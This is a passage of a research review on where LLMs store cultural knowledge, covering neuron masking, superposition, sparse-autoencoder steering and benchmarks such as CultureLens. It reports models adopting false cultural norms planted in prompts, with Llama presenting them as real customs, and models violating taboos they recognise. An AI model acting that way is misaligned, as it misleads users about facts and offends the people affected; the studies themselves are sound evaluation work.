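A successful edit shows that changing the edited components is enough to change the behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour was located in them before the edit. This objection applies less directly to CULNIG's masking tests, because setting a neuron to zero removes what it contributes, while an optimized edit can insert something new. But it would apply fully to anyone who edited the culture-rich layers and took success as proof that the knowledge was stored there.

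### Criticism of the knowledge-neuron thesis

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether MLP neurons store facts. They took the method that Dai and colleagues used to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT and applied it to grammar, where it worked just as well. It found the same neuron for every word pair with "these" or "those", and another neuron for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of the pairs with "that". These neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons it found for facts.

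Masking the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. Masking the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons contain patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

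They also checked whether ROME's edits changed a model's knowledge or only how it completed a particular sentence. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

The second part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a model might store the two directions of a fact separately, so editing one would leave the other unchanged. The original fact could still be knowledge without having a single location. But separate storage would also weaken the claim that one neuron stores what British preschoolers eat.

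The 5.2 percent figure doesn't apply to CULNIG, which masks thousands of neurons and changes many answers. The grammar result is more relevant because an attribution method will return the highest-scoring neurons for whatever behaviour the researcher chooses. Finding a small set with high scores therefore isn't evidence that those neurons store facts. Niu and colleagues argue that researchers need to study the whole circuit that produces an answer, including attention.

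More recent work hasn't settled where facts are stored. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the original account. It compares two ordinary language models with two that generate text by filling in masked words in any order. In all four, causal tracing and direct editing tests both pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found about individual facts. A region can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing can't predict which layer is best for a particular fact.

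*SCAN* (2026), however, reports two peaks in attribution for ordinary facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, one in the shallow layers and one in the middle to deep layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies in which editing later layers worked better than editing early MLPs. It also lists the location of factual knowledge among the field's open problems and warns that many edits change a model's output without changing the knowledge it can reason with.

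### Training the culture-rich modules

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether they could protect cultural knowledge during fine-tuning by using the location of culture-general neurons to choose which modules to train.

They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on either QNLI or MRPC, two of the general language tests from the masking experiments, and updated only about 10 percent of the parameters in each run. In one group of runs, they updated the modules with the most culture-general neurons, the MLPs in layers 7 and 9 to 14. In the other, they updated modules chosen at random from those with no culture-general neurons. These were mostly attention modules, a few in the first layers and the rest in layer 27 or above, plus the MLPs in layers 41 and 43.

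Each run lasted 600 steps with 16 examples per step, and the model was tested every 200 steps. The experiment was repeated at three learning rates, which control how far each step changes the weights. The table shows how the scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench changed.

| Learning rate | Culture-rich modules | Modules with no culture-general neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
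| 0.00003 | Scores fell | Little change |
| 0.00005 | Scores fell early in training | Scores fell as training continued |

At the middle learning rate, the model improved on its training task whichever modules Yamamoto and colleagues trained, so training the modules without culture-general neurons was clearly the better choice. At the lowest rate, the choice of modules made almost no difference to cultural scores. At the highest, avoiding the culture-rich modules delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. They acknowledge that a suitable learning rate can avoid the forgetting, but still recommend training the modules without culture-general neurons.

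This result is useful for fine-tuning Gemma-3-12B, but it is much weaker evidence that the culture-general neurons are the reason for the effect. The two groups of modules differ in depth, and one consists entirely of MLPs while the other is mostly attention. If the early-to-middle MLPs hold facts of all kinds, training them on QNLI could damage the model's knowledge of capital cities just as much as its knowledge of British snacks. The experiment didn't test the model on other kinds of facts, so it can't rule this out.

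Culture-general neurons are also sparse in the culture-rich modules, making up 3,880 of the 107,520 MLP neurons, or 3.6 percent. Training changed the weights of the other 96.4 percent as well. Updating the same number of parameters at the same learning rate also doesn't guarantee equal disruption, because a change in layer 10 affects the input to nearly forty later layers, while a change in layer 43 affects only four. In the runs at the lowest and highest learning rates, the score on the training task improved except when the culture-rich modules were trained on QNLI. That exception may be a sign of more general damage.

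### Separating the explanations

The most direct comparison would train the same seven MLPs in two runs. In the first, the experimenter would freeze the weights of the 3,880 culture-general neurons and train everything else in those modules. In the second, they would freeze 3,880 other neurons from the same layers, matched for activation size, and train the rest, including the culture-general ones. Depth, module type and the number of trained parameters would then be the same in both runs.

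If cultural scores held up much better in the first run than in the second, the culture-general neurons would be important in their own right. If the scores fell equally in both, depth or module type would be the more likely explanation, but this wouldn't be conclusive because freezing a neuron's weights doesn't stop its input from changing when earlier neurons change. Both runs should also include questions about other facts, such as mountains and moons, to show whether any protection is specific to culture.

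A second experiment could separate depth from module type by training four groups:

| | Layers 7 to 14 | Layers 40 to 47 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Many culture-general neurons | Few or none |
| Attention | Few | Few or none |

One MLP in Gemma-3-12B has nearly as many parameters as four attention modules, so the groups would need different numbers of modules to be the same size. It would also be better to compare the runs at the same QNLI score instead of after the same number of steps.

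*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is a good template for this kind of experiment. Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama-3.1-8B new words, facts, rules and procedures while restricting training to early, middle or late layers, and ran controls with roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. The best layers to train depended on the material. For new words, training the early layers gave 97.2 percent accuracy on direct and reworded questions, close to the 99.7 percent from training all layers. For new facts, training the early layers worked poorly and training the late layers worked best of the three, though training all layers worked better still.

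Yamamoto and colleagues also suggest using the culture-rich modules to improve a model's cultural knowledge. They propose applying editing methods to these modules, or adding new knowledge by training only the neurons there that aren't culture-general, to preserve existing knowledge. They tested neither idea. Work on editing gives little reason to assume that the layers where masking does the most damage are the best ones to edit, and Ramnauth and Scassellati's results suggest that later layers may be better for learning new facts.

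A proper test would edit the culture-rich layers to change one BLEnD answer, such as the common preschool snack in the UK, and then make the same change in other layers with an equally well-optimized edit. The change should hold when the question is reworded, asked in the short-answer format, or reversed to ask which country's preschoolers commonly eat that snack. Answers about preschool snacks in other countries should stay the same.

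## Is a single neuron the right unit?

Scoring neurons, masking them and mapping their layers is informative only if a label can describe what a neuron does. Many researchers doubt that it can, because neurons are often "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that helps a model answer questions about British snacks may help just as much with questions about car engines. In October and November 2026, however, several groups published evidence that this problem is smaller than most of the field had assumed.

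### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a distinct pattern of activation across several neurons. The patterns overlap, but little enough that later layers can still distinguish them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. To read a concept, later layers multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's pattern, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero.

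| | British snacks | Car engines | Chess openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation of neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Reading, no masking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading, neuron 1 masked | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reading, neuron 2 masked | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If only one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are 0. If snacks and engines come up together, their readings are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, which is why a neuron could respond to unrelated concepts.

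A researcher who tests this layer only on snack questions will find that the snack reading depends entirely on neuron 1. Masking that neuron wipes out the snack reading but leaves the readings for engines and chess openings at 0.75, which may well be enough to get questions about engines right. Neuron 1 would look like a "snack neuron", although it is active for all three concepts. With neuron 2 masked, engines and chess openings both read 0.25 whichever of them is present, so the model can no longer tell them apart.

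Polysemantic neurons don't always indicate superposition, as explained in the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Two neurons can jointly represent two concepts even when each concept could have its own neuron. With or without superposition, the label "culture neuron" is unreliable for a polysemantic neuron, because it reflects only how the neuron responded to the questions the researcher asked.

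### One neuron, hundreds of questions

Yamamoto and colleagues examined five neurons in Gemma-3-12B question by question: the highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring culture-general neurons, and the top neurons for Iran and South Korea. The top culture-general neuron had a positive score on 29 percent of the questions where the model gave the right answer a probability above one half, and its high scores came from questions on different topics and countries. The top South Korea neuron scored highly on questions about both Koreas, and the top Iran neuron scored highly on questions about Iran and Azerbaijan.

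Yamamoto and colleagues argue that the top culture-general neuron encodes pieces of knowledge. If so, it encodes many of them, because its score is positive on 29 percent of the items analyzed. The model answers about 64 percent of BLEnD's test items correctly. If it does equally well on the items used for selection, the analysis covers roughly 8,000 of them, and the neuron has a positive score on about 2,300. Many items repeat a question with different options, but those 2,300 still cover more than 400 different facts.

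The same figures show how many neurons share a fact. If a typical culture-general neuron has a positive score on a quarter of the questions, then a typical question gets positive scores from about 2,000 of the 8,087 neurons. But many of those scores may be tiny, and this method counts a score of 0.00001 the same as 0.1. Reporting how much of a neuron's total score comes from its twenty highest-scoring questions would be more informative.

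Yamamoto and colleagues write that these neurons encode various kinds of concepts, which is close to the definition of a polysemantic neuron. So their interpretation differs from the sceptical one mainly on whether all of those concepts are cultural. Neither the plots nor the masking tests settle this, because the plots include only cultural questions and none of the comparison benchmarks in the masking tests measures recall of uncommon facts.

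Scoring the same five neurons on questions about moons or chemical elements would help, as would scoring a few hundred random neurons on BLEnD. Without the random neurons as a baseline, it's hard to know whether 29 percent is low, since the figure for an ordinary neuron might be similar.

The Iran neuron is easier to explain, because Iran and Azerbaijan share customs and a single function could cover both. But a neuron that contributes to only 38 percent of the Iranian questions presumably has a narrower function than representing Iran as a whole.

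### Features instead of neurons

Zou and colleagues argue that superposition makes neurons the wrong unit for studying culture, and they use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector $h$ from inside the model as a sum of a few features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $z_j$, and for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. In the two-neuron layer, an SAE could learn three features, one for each concept. An experimenter could then remove the snack feature without affecting engines or chess openings, which isn't possible by masking either neuron.

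Zou and colleagues report features that respond selectively to particular cultures, even when the text is paraphrased or the task format changes. Removing these features selectively lowered performance on tasks that depend on culture, and strengthening them changed the cultural knowledge in the model's output. They conclude that the features are necessary and sufficient, and that models represent cultural knowledge separately from wording.

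The paraphrase test is a useful addition, since CULNIG doesn't check whether an individual neuron still responds when the wording changes. But a paraphrase normally keeps names such as "Diwali" or "the UK", so a feature that only responds to names could pass.

Switching to SAEs doesn't remove the older confounds either. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues) found features strongly tied to particular languages, so a feature that fires on Chinese cultural text could still be a feature for Chinese. The usual summary scores for SAEs are also often too crude to show whether a feature reflects something the model learned.

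Some researchers agree that neurons are the wrong unit but prefer alternatives to SAEs. *Language over Content* (2025) studies cultural questions with transcoders, which learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input, whereas SAEs reconstruct a single vector. It argues that SAEs don't support general conclusions about a model because the way they describe it depends on the input. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that a basic unit should describe the model's activity accurately and stay stable across texts, and that neither neurons nor learned features meet both criteria.

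Direct evidence also supports using neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, then used gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through the neurons. CULNIG's score belongs to the same family of methods, so its use of neurons is at least defensible.

### Steering towards a country

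The most detailed work on culture with SAEs is by Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They wanted to know whether models write bland or American-sounding text because they lack knowledge of other countries or because prompts fail to bring it out. They used 4,334 statements about 22 countries, about half from an existing collection and half written by GPT-4.1 to add rarer facts. The method has four steps:

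1. Run each statement through the model and record the highest strength that each SAE feature reaches at any token.
2. Rank the features by mutual information with the country label, which measures how much a feature's strength reveals about the country, and keep the top ones.
3. Average the kept features over each country's statements to get a profile $p_c$.
4. Subtract the average profile of the other 21 countries, convert the difference into a vector $v$ using the features' directions, and add it to the running vector while the model writes.

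The last step is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Ranking features by mutual information favours those that divide the countries into large groups over those specific to one country. If all 22 countries have the same number of statements, a feature that is active on every statement about Japan and on no others carries 0.27 bits of information about a statement's country. A feature that is active on every statement about 11 of the countries, and on none about the rest, carries a full bit. This may be why Khanuja and colleagues found so many shared features, including features for olive oil around the Mediterranean and a tea feature that most countries share. The subtraction in the fourth step partly corrects for this. If Japan is one of the 11 countries, the shared feature gets a weight of 0.52 in Japan's vector, while the feature unique to Japan gets 1.

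The researchers tested the vectors by giving models creative-writing prompts and having two language models judge the results. They compared the steered text with text from the same prompts plus the words "I am from" and the country's name. For Gemma-2-9B, the judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. Its cultural content was rarer in 53 percent and more common in 17 percent. The rest were ties, including every case where the judges disagreed. Steering still helped when the prompt already named the country.

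These are good results, but "I am from Japan" is a weak baseline. It doesn't request anything unusual, and the experimenters could tune $\alpha$ while the prompt stayed fixed. A fairer baseline would request lesser-known local details.

### What steering can show

Steering tests whether a signal is enough to change the output, not whether the output depends on it. It can also reveal knowledge that the model has but rarely uses, which masking can't do. The steering vector contains no sentences about Japan, so if the model starts to mention an obscure but real Japanese festival, the festival must come from the model's weights, or at least from a good guess. Khanuja and colleagues infer that poor elicitation is often a bigger problem than missing knowledge, though this varies by country.

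But successful steering doesn't show that the added vector contains the knowledge. The vector may only strengthen the signal for "Japan", leaving the rest of the model to retrieve facts about festivals as it would if the prompt had named the country. CULNIG is designed to discard neurons that carry such a signal as superficial, though they could be the most effective neurons for steering.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes. Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness give reason for caution, because optimized edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to the chosen heads. Khanuja and colleagues add many features together at every layer, so their results don't show what any one feature does. To justify using the SAE, its vector would have to work better than the difference between the model's average state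 on Japanese statements and its average state on the rest, which can be computed without any features.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the fixed output vectors of individual MLP neurons steered model behaviour about as well as trained methods. One way to test the top South Korea neuron is to add its output vector while Gemma writes about an unnamed country. If the text becomes recognizably Korean, the neuron's output carries something general about Korea, but if the text fills up with one food or one sport, the label "South Korea" is too broad.

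### Do most neurons have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and gave up on neurons too early. A gated neuron can have a positive or a negative activation, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were still unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

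On this account, most neurons that look polysemantic first detected one thing and later came to detect related things too. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

The Iran neuron could easily have developed in this way, with Azerbaijan as an offshoot. But the essay's examples are narrow functions like "Titanic", not broad ones like "British culture". If most neurons are that specific, a single neuron is the right unit, but the labels are probably wrong. Many of the neurons that CULNIG assigns to a country would be neurons for a dish, a holiday or a school system that matters there. This wouldn't explain a culture-general neuron that helps with food, work and sport in many countries. Such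 a neuron might instead help match an answer to the country in the question.

CULNIG also gives each neuron one score per question, whether its activation is positive or negative. A neuron could contribute to Iranian questions when its activation is positive and to Azerbaijani questions when it is negative, adding vectors that point in opposite directions. Sorting the existing scores by activation sign would show how often this happens.

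*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. The paper traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

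They also set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, which raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9 percent. Strong activations had most of the influence and were the easiest to describe. This is moderately encouraging for CULNIG, because its score multiplies activation by gradient and keeps the highest value, which probably selects mostly strong activations.

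However, a small rise in average loss can hide a complete failure on rare facts. Suppose the average loss is 2 per token, so a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058. If one token in a thousand depends on a fact like what British preschoolers eat, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.005. Losing all such knowledge could therefore account for less than a tenth of the 2.9 percent rise. Running BLEnD with the weak activations removed would test cultural knowledge much better.

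testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related objection, which is that the findings may depend on the texts that Goodfire used. The post asks for tests on unusual material such as gibberish and jailbreak prompts. Text about daily life in Assam or West Java belongs on the list too. A neuron with one job on ordinary web text could have a second job that appears only on text of this kind, and a count of typical modes would hardly register it.

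### One concept at a time

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests a different reason why neurons looked so confusing. Earlier researchers mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap asked what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

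This suggests a third explanation for the 29 percent. A neuron that adds "fruit" when the context calls for a healthy food would help answer questions about British preschool snacks, desserts in another country and vitamin C. CULNIG would probably select it as culture-general, even though it wouldn't represent anything about a culture, just as a neuron that favours "badminton" wouldn't. The cultural knowledge would lie in whatever makes the neuron fire for the UK and not for a country where preschoolers eat something else. The existing scores could be used to test this explanation too, by checking whether the questions on which a neuron scores highest tend to have the same answer.

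Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The first finding counts against any claim that a single neuron is needed for an answer, and it fits the redundancy found in the masking tests. The second gives researchers a way to check a large set of neurons. At least 7,300 of Gemma-3-12B's culture-general neurons are MLP neurons with output vectors that can be translated into words. The label "culture-general" is accurate if most of those words concern food, customs and countries, but not if they are mostly option letters and connecting words.

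### More neurons in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds for other models. It measured how many MLP neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Within each family of dense models (those with one MLP per layer), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number rose sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

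The study also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because each expert sees only certain tokens. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method had almost the same effect. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model. All six models that Yamamoto and colleagues masked are dense, so Goodfire's figures may not apply to them.

These counts give a second baseline for CULNIG's "less than 1 percent." The culture-general set in Gemma-3-27B has 14,273 neurons, about 5 percent of the 286,000 needed for an average token. For Qwen3-14B, the share is about 4 percent. Even if every culture-general neuron were active on a question about British snacks, the model would still use some twenty times as many others. Most of those presumably handle grammar, format and general meaning, but it is hard to argue that the small set produces the answer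 by itself.

### Where superposition might remain

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, starts from the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on the context. The disagreement with Shone and Dunlap is smaller than it looks, because a neuron can contribute to many features over a whole dataset while contributing to only one at a time.

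Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that superposition occurs in the running vector but not in the MLP neurons. The running vector has to carry everything that later layers might need, so compression is more useful there. Superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. If Linsefors is right, SAEs and neurons suit different parts of the model. Features would be the better unit in the running vector, where Khanuja and colleagues apply their SAEs, and single neurons would be adequate in the MLPs, where CULNIG mostly selects its neurons.

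The evidence from late 2026 concerns MLP neurons, though, and up to 786 of Gemma-3-12B's culture-general neurons are dimensions of attention vectors. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron is one of these. It has no output vector to translate into words or to steer with, so finding out what it does would require comparing where the model attends with and without it on each question.

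## Knowing a custom and acting on it

When Gemma-3-12B gets a question about British snacks wrong, its weights may not contain the answer, the prompt may fail to elicit an answer they do contain, or the model may follow something else in the prompt instead. A benchmark score can't distinguish these cases. Masking neurons alone can't either, because a neuron the model needs may help it use a fact without storing it.

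Arif and colleagues designed the CultureLens benchmark to separate these cases. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The first two are also among the models in which Yamamoto and colleagues masked neurons.

### A birthday present in Indonesia

CultureLens has 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. A language model wrote them from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes customs country by country. In one scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, people in Indonesia don't open gifts as soon as they receive them.

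The prompt can name Indonesia as the setting. It can also state the true norm, or a false one that says people open gifts immediately. The model either chooses between two options (set the gift aside or open it right away) or writes its own advice, which two other language models compare with the documented custom. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the custom.

| The prompt adds | Llama, choice | Llama, free | Gemma, choice | Gemma, free | Qwen, choice | Qwen, free |
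|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

When the prompt contained a false norm, the three models' free answers agreed with the real custom only 17.6, 16.2 and 42.9 percent of the time, which is worse than with no information. In the choice format, all three scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they were following the false norm. For example, when given only the country, Llama wrote that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite, but it wrote that declining is impolite when the prompt added a false norm.

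A model may be right to accept such a claim, since the user may know more about the party than the model does. In 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt, and in 5 it also described the real custom before deferring. Llama's answers are harder to defend, because in 12 of 15 it presented the false norm as the country's actual custom.

### Blocking the false norm

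Arif and colleagues tested what the models would have answered without drawing on the false norm. They left the norm in the prompt but set the attention to its tokens from every token after the user's message to zero. They did this on 400 scenarios, which they split by whether the model had given the right free answer when given only the country. The table shows the percentage of free answers that agreed with the real custom.

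| False norm | Llama, known | Llama, not known | Gemma, known | Gemma, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 25.5 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 13.9 | 85.7 | 25.8 |

Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers instead overwrote the model's internal states for the norm with the average state of the scenario text. This raised agreement on known items from 53.3 to 93.4 percent.

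Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm overrides the models' knowledge without removing it. This is right, but the high figures in the last row partly follow from the design. With the norm blocked everywhere, the model is more or less answering the prompt that names only the country, and the "known" items are the ones it got right on that prompt. A prompt also can't delete anything from the weights. The result still usefully shows that a model can fail on over 80 percent of a set of questions while having what it needs to answer most of them.

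Blocking the norm only in a band of middle layers had most of the effect of blocking it in every layer: 73 percent in Llama (layers 12 to 15) and 86 percent in Gemma (layers 18 to 23). Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers had almost no effect. Gemma's middle band comes shortly after the MLP layers where CULNIG found the most culture-general neurons. The model might therefore retrieve a custom first and then replace it with the stated norm, but no one has tested this order.

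### When the right answer isn't knowledge either

The models' agreement with the real custom depended heavily on the wording around a false norm. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, agreement fell to between 5 and 7.5 percent in all three models. When the user added a sentence doubting the norm, agreement rose to 43.2 percent in Llama, 59.5 percent in Gemma and 91.0 percent in Qwen.

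Some of Qwen's improvement can't come from knowledge of the country, because Qwen scored only about 75 percent when the prompt contained no norm. Doubt about a claim suggests the opposite is true, and in CultureLens the opposite of the false norm is the right answer.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Arif and colleagues trained each model on examples that included false norms and corrections of them. On countries that weren't in the training data, the trained Llama gave the right answer 85.9 percent of the time when the prompt stated a false norm, but only 68.2 percent when it named just the country, so the false norm had become a clue to the right answer. The training also reduced how often Llama followed genuine requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on, from 74.9 to 25.6 percent. Adding examples of requests to the training fixed this.

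Training can improve a model's recall of customs while making it less likely to rely on them. The clearest example is training only on prompts that named the country. For countries in the training data, this raised Llama's agreement from 58.6 to 70.4 percent when the prompt named just the country, but lowered it from 17.3 to 5.7 percent when the prompt also stated a false norm.

### Heads and features instead of neurons

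Arif and colleagues intervened on attention heads and SAE features but not on individual neurons. In Llama, blocking the false norm in eight heads raised agreement from 18.0 to 46.5 percent, about the same as blocking it in all 128 heads of the middle band. Blocking it in eight random heads raised agreement only to 20.5 percent. In Gemma, the eight best heads accounted for only about a fifth of the band's effect, so the effect seems to be spread across many more heads.

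Selecting components by how well they predict behaviour can mislead, because an SAE feature can predict behaviour while having little effect on it. One feature in layer 34 of Qwen was active on 89 percent of the answers that kept to the real custom despite a false norm, and on 37 percent of the others. Yet switching it off left agreement unchanged at 46.2 percent, and switching it on raised agreement only to 49.5 percent. The feature therefore does little to make the model reject false norms, and mostly reflects computation elsewhere in the model.

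### Choosing the right option and writing it

Models also did better at choosing the documented behaviour than at producing it, even without a false norm. When the prompt named the country, Llama chose the right option 75.6 percent of the time but wrote advice that agreed with the custom only 58.2 percent of the time. Arif and colleagues take this as a sign that models often recognize a custom without producing it.

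Guessing could explain much of the difference, though. A model that guesses between two options is right as often as it is wrong. Llama chose the wrong option in 24.4 percent of scenarios, so it could easily have made about as many lucky guesses. It chose correctly but wrote something else in 26.7 percent, only slightly more. The same calculation gives 12.7 percent for Qwen, where the actual figure was 16.5, and 16.3 percent for Gemma, where it was 25.7. Only Gemma's figure is much higher than guessing would produce. (Models don't guess quite at random, so this is a rough check.)

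The content of the free answers is better evidence. In 36 of 60 sampled answers that the judges rated as partly agreeing with the custom, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the customary behaviour. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks, although the documented custom is to spend much of one's free time with family. When the prompt added a sentence about the value behind the custom, Gemma put visiting family first. That sentence may have revealed part of the answer, but it probably also helped Gemma select what was relevant from the many things it associates with Hungary.

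He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap for taboos in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. They collected about 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models directly whether such acts are acceptable, and also hid each taboo in an ordinary request. An invented example is a request for help writing a card to go with the hat. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B recognized a taboo when asked directly but violated it in the ordinary request in 48 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and the language.

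In English, GPT-4o-mini violated 71 percent of the taboos it recognized and 73 percent of the few it didn't, as calculated from the paper's figures. Recognizing a taboo made almost no difference to whether the model violated it. The model may rarely use what it knows unless someone asks. Or the recognition test may have been too lenient, since GPT-4o-mini passed it for 95 percent of the taboos but answered only 76 percent of the direct questions correctly.

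### When only the language suggests a country

When the prompt didn't name a country, the models in the CultureLens experiments tended to recommend the customs of English-speaking countries. Their free answers agreed with the customs of five such countries 22 to 26 points more often than with those of the other 70. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points. But many people ask questions in their own language without naming their country.

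When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap using questions with two possible answers, one of them American. One question asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The paper compares a Turkish version that doesn't name a country with an English version that begins "I live in Turkey", and does the same for Russian, French and Bengali.

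Naming the country raised the share of local answers by 35 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and by 22 in Gemma-2-27B. The increase was also smaller in the larger Llama 3.1 model, at 20 points with 70 billion parameters compared with 37 with 8 billion.

This comparison changes the language and the cue together, so the models' weaker Turkish or Bengali could explain part of the gap. But adding one word from the culture before the question, such as the name of a local dish or currency, made the gap much smaller in every model and language. A model can't learn from one word which names or drinks are common in Turkey, so the models must already have had much of that knowledge.

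However, an answer marked wrong isn't always a mistake when the question doesn't name a country. Someone who writes in French may live in Senegal, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about which city the user lives in when it had no other context. Naming the United States also improved answers to English questions, which suggests that some questions are too vague without a country.

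Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. They took Gemma-2-9B's average internal state on prompts that named a country, subtracted its average state on prompts that didn't, and added the difference at a single layer while the model answered. In their April 2025 preprint, this raised the share of Turkish answers from 56 to 70 percent, compared with 91 percent when the prompt named Turkey.

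A vector averaged over every culture except Turkey's still raised the share to 68 percent. It can hardly contain facts about Turkish names or drinks, so it must help the model use knowledge that is already in the weights. There was a similar improvement on questions with options from several cultures, which suggests that the vector did more than steer the model away from the American option. These results are stronger evidence for a general signal than the steering experiments with SAEs, which used a separate vector for each country.

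The study also copied internal states between prompts to find the layers involved. Naming the country and changing only the language both had their largest effects in roughly layers 23 to 30 of Gemma-2-9B's 42, but the effect of language was weaker. The two cues may therefore feed into the same later process.

### Consequences for neuron scores

CULNIG scores neurons on BLEnD questions that name the country, list the right answer among the options and don't contain a competing claim. If named and implied countries do feed into the same process, these questions should be good at finding the neurons in it. But they are likely to miss at least three kinds of component:

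- A neuron that strengthens the signal for Indonesia when the prompt is in Indonesian has little to add to an English question that already names Indonesia.
- A component that weighs a stated norm against knowledge of the country has nothing to weigh.
- A neuron that makes the model bring up a custom unprompted matters less when the custom is one of four options.

CULNIG's controls might remove some of these components. The attention heads that read a stated norm probably also help the model read CountryRC's passages, so CULNIG could discard their query and key dimensions as superficial.

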